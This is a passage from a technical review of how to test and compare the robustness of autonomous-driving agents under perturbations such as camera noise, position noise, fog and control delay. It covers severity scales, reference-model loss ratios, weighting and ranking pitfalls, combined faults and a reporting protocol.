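With only three runs per variant, an agent that passes every time could still have a true chance of passing as low as 29%. Fitting one curve to all the widths helps, because the estimate at each width also uses the runs at neighbouring widths, but the intervals are probably still too narrow. When all three runs at a width agree, redrawing them always gives the same result, so the interval includes no uncertainty from that width. This is also why version 3 of PlanT 2.0 has an interval of 0.50–0.50. The agent never stopped in 12 runs at blocked corridors, but an agent that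 stops 26% of the time could produce the same result.

Outcomes tend to vary most near the boundary. Li and colleagues had InterFuser merge in front of an approaching car, which they placed at distances around a critical value calculated from the vehicles' braking and acceleration. They ran each setup five times. At one distance near the critical value, InterFuser merged safely twice, waited safely once, hit the other car once and was hit by it once. Because three of the five runs were safe, a test with only three runs could have missed both collisions.

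Testing all seven driving agents took Bulat and colleagues about 220 hours on one graphics processor, and ten runs per variant would take more than 700. Testers can save time by adding runs only for variants near the boundary. For the 12 corridor widths, running each three times and the four most uncertain seven more times takes 64 runs per agent instead of 120. *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) uses a similar approach to find pairs of nearly identical starting states where one leads to success and the other to failure. It repeats each state three times during the search and the surviving pairs ten times at the end.

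This saving is risky if an agent fails in more than one part of the range. A search that started at the deep end of the cluttered scene, where TFv6 passed every time, could miss TFv6's refusals in front of an open lane. *Make Full Use of Testing Information* (2025) reduces this risk by sometimes ignoring the boundaries it has already found, especially early in the search, so that it also samples the rest of the range.

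## Comparing robustness across perturbation types

Suppose an agent needs a corridor at least 2.8 metres wide and can cope with delays of up to 200 milliseconds. Metres and milliseconds have no common scale, so these limits don't show whether narrow corridors or late commands are the agent's greater weakness. Testers have the same problem whenever they rank perturbations by harm or agents by overall robustness. Differences in sensors, training and test routes make such rankings even harder.

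### Severity levels have no common unit

Most test suites number their severities, but two perturbations with the same number are not necessarily equally severe. For Fang and colleagues, severity 3 of position noise is a random error with a standard deviation of one metre in position and two degrees in heading. In the 2025 comparison by Lambertenghi and colleagues, severity 3 of fog is the middle of five steps that the researchers set by eye. The number of levels also varies. When Lambertenghi and colleagues tested a real car, level 3 was the strongest setting for LiDAR but the middle one for the camera.

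A higher severity level does not always do more harm. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), which tested nine models that answer questions about images, reports that glass blur did the most harm at its lowest setting and the least at its highest, on both sets of questions. The corruptions were the same in every run, so random noise can't explain the pattern. In open-loop tests by Fang and colleagues, UniAD's average planning error fell from 1.85 to 1.68 metres between severities 2 and 3 of combined position noise and motion blur, although its collision rate rose slightly. Testers therefore need results at several levels to describe how an agent responds to even one perturbation.

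### Matching by image distance

One way to compare camera perturbations is to choose settings that change the image by the same amount, but simple measures of that change work badly. *AegisBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding people in aerial search-and-rescue images, includes smoke haze and dust haze. At the highest severity, both leave almost the same image contrast (0.0475 and 0.0489), yet one detector found 39% of the people in one haze and 6% in the other. *AegisBench* uses contrast only to check that each haze gets thicker from level to level.

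More elaborate pixel measures have the same problem. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (Zhang, Prasse and colleagues, 2026) sets the severities of ten corruptions with two standard measures of image quality, one for pixel errors and one for structural similarity. At the highest severity, one image classifier's accuracy fell from 70% on clean images to 47% with patches of the image masked and 5% under Gaussian noise.

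Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Training Against Image Corruption for Learning-based Steering*, used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) instead. An image-recognition network called Inception turns every image into a list of features. The distance then compares the clean and perturbed image sets by the mean *μ* and covariance *Σ* of their features:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

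Shen and colleagues used Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) to compare nine perturbations of recorded driving images: blur, noise, lens distortion and changes to six colour and brightness channels. A network predicted the steering angle from each image. At equal FID, the network was least sensitive to blur and noise and most sensitive to changes in brightness. Darkening and lightening the same colour channel also had different effects.

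They preferred FID to plain pixel distance because the sensitivities differed more on the FID scale. These larger differences help to find a network's weak points, but they also show that perturbations with equal FID can differ in difficulty. Matching perturbations by FID equalises the change in Inception's features, and a steering network may depend on other features.

FID also doesn't measure where the damage is. A black patch over the sky and one over a pedestrian can cover the same number of pixels, so *Hidden Hazards* (2026) keeps the kind of corruption the same and varies its position relative to the hazard. Image distance can't be used for position noise or late commands, because they leave the image unchanged.

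### Matching by a reference model's loss

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced a set of 15 image corruptions at five severities each. Their corruption error compares a model's error rate *E* with that of a fixed reference model, the early image classifier AlexNet. For corruption *c*, summed over severities *s*, it is

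$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_s E_{s,c}}{\sum_s E^{\text{ref}}_{s,c}}$$

A hard corruption raises both error rates, so the ratio partly corrects for difficulty. A second version first subtracts each model's error on clean images. The equivalent for driving is the agent's absolute drop divided by the reference agent's:

$$\text{loss ratio}_c = \frac{B - P_c}{B^{\text{ref}} - P^{\text{ref}}_c}$$

This method can compare any perturbations that affect a driving score, such as fog and position noise. For example, the reference might lose 30 points in fog and 5 with position noise.

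| Agent | Lost in fog | Lost to position noise | Loss ratios | Mean ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 15 points | 15 points | 0.50 and 3.00 | 1.75 |
| Second agent | 25 points | 8 points | 0.83 and 1.60 | 1.22 |

The first agent loses the same number of points to fog and to position noise, but its ratio is good for fog and bad for position noise. The second agent has the better mean ratio even though it loses more points in total, 33 against 30. Dividing by the reference's loss implicitly weights each perturbation, so a point lost to position noise counts six times as much as a point lost in fog.

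These weights depend on the reference. If the reference had lost 4 points to position noise instead of 5, the first agent's ratio would be 3.75 instead of 3.00. Random variation between runs can easily cause a one-point difference. A reference without a camera would lose nothing in fog, so the ratio for fog would be undefined.

The method also assumes that the same perturbations are hard for both models. Zhang and colleagues found some support for this on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, where ten corruptions at the highest severity ranked in the same order of harm for all three of their classifiers. But the classifiers share an image encoder, and on a set of bird photographs they differed even in which corruption did the least harm. A reference agent is therefore most useful for comparing agents with similar sensors and networks.

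### Physical units and frequency on real roads

Severities in physical units are easier to interpret. Lambertenghi and colleagues' test car has a positioning system accurate to about two centimetres, while the mildest position noise that Fang and colleagues used has a standard deviation of 20 centimetres. An error of that size would be a serious fault in this car but is ordinary for basic satellite positioning. Wang and colleagues measured SWIFT's score with a 100-millisecond delay, which is close to the agent's own computing time.

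Converting different perturbations to metres still doesn't make them comparable, because it leaves out their direction. At 10 m/s, a car travels one metre along the road during a 100-millisecond delay, but a one-metre position error to the side can put it across the lane line.

Testers could also weight each perturbation by how often it occurs. If condition *k* is present during a share *f* of all driving and causes a relative drop *d*, the expected loss is

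$$\text{expected loss} = \sum_k f_k \, d_k$$

Suppose light fog is present 2% of the time and lowers an agent's score by 10%, while a positioning fault is present 0.1% of the time and lowers it by 80%. Fog then contributes 0.2 percentage points to the expected loss and the fault 0.08, so fog matters more on average even though the fault is eight times as harmful when it occurs.

This approach needs reliable data on how often each perturbation occurs where the car will drive, and such data are hard to find. *AegisBench* does not claim that its severities match real incidents. Shen and colleagues note that FID values below 50 are more common in practice, which is too vague for calculating weights. An expected loss can also make a rare fault look unimportant even if it nearly always causes a crash.

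For most tests, physical units are the best choice for reporting severities, because readers can later apply their own reference agent or frequencies.

### Agents that a perturbation cannot reach

LiDAR noise can't lower the score of an agent without LiDAR, so counting that zero loss in an average across noise types reduces the agent's average loss. For example, if a camera-only agent loses 40% of its score to camera noise, its average loss across camera and LiDAR noise is 20%, the same as that of an agent with both sensors that loses 20% to each type of noise.

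A car without LiDAR is immune to LiDAR faults. Someone choosing a car should count this immunity, but a developer who wants to know how well a network copes with damaged input should leave the result blank.

Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion*, left it blank. They tested agents on the Longest6 routes with faults in the camera, the LiDAR or both. Their own agent, VG-SAF, estimates how reliable each part of the sensor data is and gives damaged parts less weight. The table shows driving scores.

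| Agent | Camera faults | LiDAR faults | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 18.4 | – | – |
| LiDAR only | – | 16.8 | – |
| TransFuser | 32.1 | 36.4 | 24.5 |
| VG-SAF | 42.6 | 44.9 | 38.2 |

Tao and colleagues conclude that TransFuser relies more on its camera than on its LiDAR. But the 4.3-point difference behind this conclusion has a standard error of about 5.8, so it could easily be due to chance. The conclusion also depends on the camera and LiDAR faults being equally severe. Tao and colleagues measure severity as the share of the sensor's data that a fault destroys, and this share varied greatly between faults. In the most severe third of cases for each fault, it averaged 91% for motion blur and 11% for a colour shift.

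A planner may not depend on every sensor it has. *GWMDriveVLA* (2026), a benchmark for vision-language driving models, cites earlier work in which camera-based planners did almost as well in open-loop tests when their cameras were blanked. Adding camera noise would reveal little about such planners.

Testers can check how much an agent relies on an input by blanking all of it in a separate run before they test with noise. If an agent loses 5 points without its camera, a 3-point loss to camera noise is more than half of what the camera contributed, but if it loses 60 points, the same loss is only one-twentieth. The check is imperfect because a blank image is also unusual, and an agent might stop for it but drive on through noise.

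The same fault can also enter different agents through different inputs. In the tests by Fang and colleagues, position noise entered UniAD through its data on the car's motion, and SparseDrive through the coordinates that place its sensor data in the world. A one-metre error may therefore not be the same test for both agents.

### Corruptions that the agent has trained on

Testing an agent on a kind of corruption it was trained on measures what it has learned about that corruption rather than its general robustness. Tao and colleagues trained VG-SAF on eight kinds of camera fault and five kinds of LiDAR fault, then tested it on the same kinds, with new routes and random seeds. VG-SAF's lead of 8.5 to 13.7 points over TransFuser is therefore much better evidence of robustness to familiar faults than to unfamiliar ones. Tao and colleagues also tried generic masks that match none of the training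 faults, but for these they measured the error of the planned path instead of the driving score.

Training on one kind of noise doesn't always protect against another. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) compared several kinds of random noise. One kind, L0 noise, changes a limited number of pixels by any amount, while the others limit the size of the change in different ways. Classifiers trained on L0 noise became very robust to it but were less robust to the other kinds than classifiers trained in other ways. Training on any of the other kinds carried over to the rest of them but not to L0 noise. A driving agent trained on one kind of noise may therefore be well prepared for some tests labelled "noise" and unprepared for others.

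*Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) proposes a way to measure how much two corruptions overlap. The tester trains two identical networks, each with one of the corruptions added to its training images, and tests both networks on both corruptions. If neither network becomes more robust to the other's corruption, the overlap score is zero. The method takes a lot of compute for driving agents because every corruption requires training another model.

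An easier remedy is to report familiar and unfamiliar perturbations separately, as Shen and colleagues did. Their steering network had a mean accuracy of 0.884 on the perturbations it had trained on and 0.829 on seven others. The second figure probably overstates how well the training carries over, because the seven included motion blur and zoom blur, which are similar to the Gaussian blur used in training.

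Developers don't always publish enough about their training to separate the effects of training data from those of model design. Bench2Drive-Robust covers camera failures, errors in the car's measured state and control delay in closed-loop driving, but *GWMDriveVLA* notes that the benchmark tests released models. A difference between two of these models may come from their training data instead of their design. *GWMDriveVLA* trains its models under one protocol to study the effect of the training method itself.

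### When subtracting the expert's drop helps

Some perturbations would cost any driver points. Testers can estimate this unavoidable loss by running a privileged expert under the same perturbation and subtracting its relative drop from the agent's:

$$d_{\text{excess}} = d_{\text{agent}} - d_{\text{expert}}$$

Suppose an agent loses 30% of its score when its commands arrive 500 milliseconds late and 25% on routes with unusual obstacles, while the expert loses 20% and 2%. The agent's excess losses are 10 and 23 percentage points, so it is weaker at handling the obstacles than the delay, even though the delay lowered its score more.

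The subtraction never changes how agents rank under a single perturbation, because it lowers all their drops by the same amount. It makes little difference when the expert's score barely drops, as on Fail2Drive.

The result is meaningful only if the expert faces the same difficulty as the agent. It does with delayed commands, disturbances to the car's motion and most changes to the scene. But the expert doesn't use a camera, so even the thickest fog doesn't lower its score. Subtracting the expert's loss of zero from the agent's loss would imply that a perfect camera-based agent could drive as fast in fog as in clear weather. With ten metres of visibility, though, a car at 50 km/h can't stop within the visible distance, because braking alone takes about 12 metres.

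A fairer reference for fog would be an expert that receives only the objects within the visible distance. Testers would still have to choose that distance, and a camera network might see slightly less or more than a person.

Subtracting the expert's loss can also hide real failures. The expert hit a protruding vending machine in every run, but other agents got past it, so the route was passable. Where testers can measure whether a route is passable, they should rely on that measurement instead.

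### One route, ten routes and 100 pairs

Published drops come from very different test sets.

| Study | Routes | Perturbation | Relative drop in driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sahu and colleagues | 1 route of 1,130 m | Attacks on the camera | Up to 99% |
| Fang and colleagues | 10 short routes | Strongest Gaussian camera noise | 4–51% |
| Gerstenecker and colleagues | 100 pairs, 219 m on average | Unfamiliar scene elements | 1–17% for learned agents |

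*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested TransFuser and InterFuser. Its 99% figure is the largest drop among many combinations of agent, attack and strength, while Gerstenecker and colleagues report drops that are each averaged over 100 pairs. The figures therefore don't show that camera attacks are six times as harmful as unfamiliar obstacles.

Route length alone can greatly change how much a perturbation lowers an agent's score. If camera noise makes an agent lose 10% of its score in each scenario, its score falls by 10% on a short route with one scenario. On a route with ten scenarios, where the penalties multiply, the agent keeps 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of its score, which is a 65% drop.

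Chance also has a large effect when there are few routes. Fang and colleagues ran five agents on Bench2Drive's ten Dev10 routes, with and without the noise.

| Agent | Clean score | Score with noise | Relative drop | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 54.56 | 52.14 | 4.4% | 2 → 2 |
| SimLingo | 89.00 | 68.63 | 22.9% | 7 → 4 |
| DriveTransformer | 55.34 | 38.74 | 30.0% | 3 → 3 |
| TF++ | 73.42 | 50.01 | 31.9% | 4 → 2 |
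| SparseDriveV2 | 82.57 | 40.56 | 50.9% | 6 → 1 |

SparseDriveV2 lost 420 points over the ten routes, so its score must have fallen on at least five of them, and the harm is probably real. But even its fall from six successful routes to one is not statistically significant, because McNemar's test gives a p-value of at least 0.06 for these counts. TCP lost 24 points in total, less than the penalty for one vehicle collision on a completed route. TF++ lost more than SimLingo even though TF++'s LiDAR was undamaged, but ten routes are too few to establish that order.

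To compare perturbation types, testers should run every perturbation on the same routes and compare the results with the same baseline. Even then, the routes may give some perturbations more chances to affect the agent than others. If only ten of 100 routes have traffic lights, a fault that makes an agent ignore red lights can affect only those ten, however dangerous it is. Testers should therefore also report results for the routes on which each perturbation could have an effect, and choose those routes before the test.

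### How weights can reverse a ranking

Even with identical routes and well-chosen severities, testers have to decide how much each perturbation counts. Suppose two agents have the following scores.

| Condition | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 90 | 60 |
| Camera noise | 60 (−33.3%) | 54 (−10.0%) |
| Position noise | 85 (−5.6%) | 30 (−50.0%) |

If camera noise and position noise have equal weights, the mean relative drop is 19.4% for A and 30% for B, so A looks more robust. If camera noise has a weight of 80% and position noise 20%, the mean is 27.8% for A and 18% for B, so B looks more robust. The ranking reverses when the weight of camera noise passes about 66%.

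A tester can cross that threshold without choosing any weights. Suppose a test of camera noise and position noise adds a second, similar kind of camera noise that gives the same results as the first. A plain average then gives camera noise two thirds of the weight, and the means become 24.1% for A and 23.3% for B, which reverses the ranking. To avoid this, testers can average the results within each group of similar perturbations, then average across the groups. The overlap score is one way to form the groups, but their weights remain a matter of judgement.

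A still has the higher score in every condition, so its mean perturbed score is higher whatever the weights. The means are 72.5 against 42 with equal weights, and 65 against 49.2 with weights of 80 and 20. A is therefore the better choice for the tested conditions. A's developer can use the relative drops to see that camera noise is the problem to work on.

### Mean, worst case, rank and full profile

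A mean score across perturbation types can hide a serious weakness to one of them. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) tested two training methods, adding Gaussian noise to the training images and training on images altered to deceive the network, on the 15 corruptions of Hendrycks and Dietterich. Both methods improved the average across corruptions but made the classifier much worse in fog and at altered contrast. A developer who looked only at the average might choose either method for a car that often drives in fog.

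The worst case reveals such a weakness. In the example, the largest relative drops are 33.3% for A and 50% for B. But this measure depends on a single condition, so one extreme setting or unlucky run can determine the result. Adding perturbations can increase the largest drop but never reduce it, so worst cases from test suites of different sizes are not comparable.

The tester can avoid the problem of units by ranking the agents within each perturbation and averaging their ranks, but this discards the size of each difference. B ranks first under camera noise and A ranks first under position noise, so both have an average rank of 1.5. They would still tie if B's drop under position noise were 6% instead of 50%. Adding another agent to the comparison can also change an agent's rank.

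A full profile shows every condition separately. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) plots performance in three CARLA driving tasks as a surface over the intensity of a corruption and its proportion. The paper's filtering method had a higher surface than the three alternatives in all three tasks. A method that does better throughout the tested range, as this one did, ranks first whatever the weights. If the surfaces cross, readers can see where each method is better but still need weights to pick an overall winner. Profiles also take many runs, since a grid of five intensities and five proportions has 25 conditions.

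### Predicting combined perturbations

Faults often occur together. Rain can blur the camera image and weaken the LiDAR signal, for example. Two simple formulas predict the combined score from the baseline *B* and the scores *P*₁ and *P*₂ under each perturbation alone:

$$P_{12} = P_1 + P_2 - B \qquad\text{or}\qquad P_{12} = \frac{P_1 P_2}{B}$$

The first assumes that the absolute drops add, and the second assumes that the retained shares multiply. For agent A, the first predicts 55.0 and the second predicts 56.7.

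Both formulas can badly misestimate the combined loss. They underestimate it for an agent that can drive with either its camera or its LiDAR, which may lose 5 points when one fails and 60 when both do. Multiplying the retained shares would have overestimated the loss in the *Shift & Drift* tests, where the planner PlanTF lost a smaller share of its score to noise in new cities than in familiar scenarios.

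Tao and colleagues' comparison does not include unperturbed runs, so it can't show which formula is better. TransFuser scored 32.1 with camera faults, 36.4 with LiDAR faults and 24.5 with both. The two separate losses add up exactly to the combined loss if the unperturbed score was 44.0, and the two retained shares multiply exactly to the combined share if it was 47.7. The standard deviations are about 7 points over three runs, so even a measured baseline would probably not show which formula fits better.

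Shen and colleagues trained their steering network on single perturbations and then tested it on images with all nine at once. Its mean accuracy was 0.746, 84% of its accuracy on single perturbations, so its robustness largely carried over. But these were predictions for individual images, where errors can't build up. The ratio also doesn't show whether either formula would have predicted the result.

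To test for an interaction, testers need four conditions: the baseline, each perturbation alone and both together. The interaction is

$$I = P_{12} - P_1 - P_2 + B$$

and is zero if the absolute drops add up. It combines four noisy scores, so with only a few runs per condition, small interactions will go unnoticed. Six perturbation types already form 15 pairs, and testers will usually have to limit themselves to pairs that are likely to occur together.

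### A reporting protocol

The following protocol combines these remedies. The right-hand column separates the steps that rest on evidence from those that rest on judgement.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Run all conditions on the same routes, with the same benchmark version, controller and penalty formula. | Evidence: each of these can change scores without any perturbation. |
| List each agent's inputs and the corruptions in its training. Mark perturbations that cannot reach the agent as "not applicable". | Evidence that training overlap matters. Leaving out the zeros is a judgement that depends on the purpose. |
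| Give severities in physical units, or as exact software settings where no unit exists, and test at least three levels. | Evidence that level numbers mislead. The number and range of levels are judgements. |
| Blank each input that a perturbation affects. Run the expert wherever it faces the same difficulty as the agent. | Judgement: both checks help with interpretation, but neither is an exact correction. |
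| Repeat baseline and perturbed runs, and calculate intervals by resampling whole routes. | Evidence: scores vary between identical runs. The number of repeats depends on the drop that testers want to detect. |
| Publish the baseline, perturbed score, absolute drop and relative drop for every condition. | Evidence: a single summary can hide weaknesses or reverse a ranking. |
| For an overall ranking, average the perturbed scores within groups of similar perturbations, then across groups. State the weights and the point at which the order changes. | Judgement: no experiment can determine how much each perturbation should count. |
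| Test the pairs of perturbations most likely to occur together. | Evidence that simple formulas can fail. The choice of pairs is a judgement. |

With six perturbation types at three severities and a baseline, the main test has 19 conditions. Running each condition three times on 100 routes takes 5,700 runs, or 475 hours at five minutes per run. Running each route once per condition takes 158 hours and still allows a paired comparison, though it can't separate the effect of a perturbation from chance on any single route. If that still takes too long, testers should drop some perturbation types before they cut the number of routes, because with only ten routes most differences between perturbations would be too uncertain to interpret.
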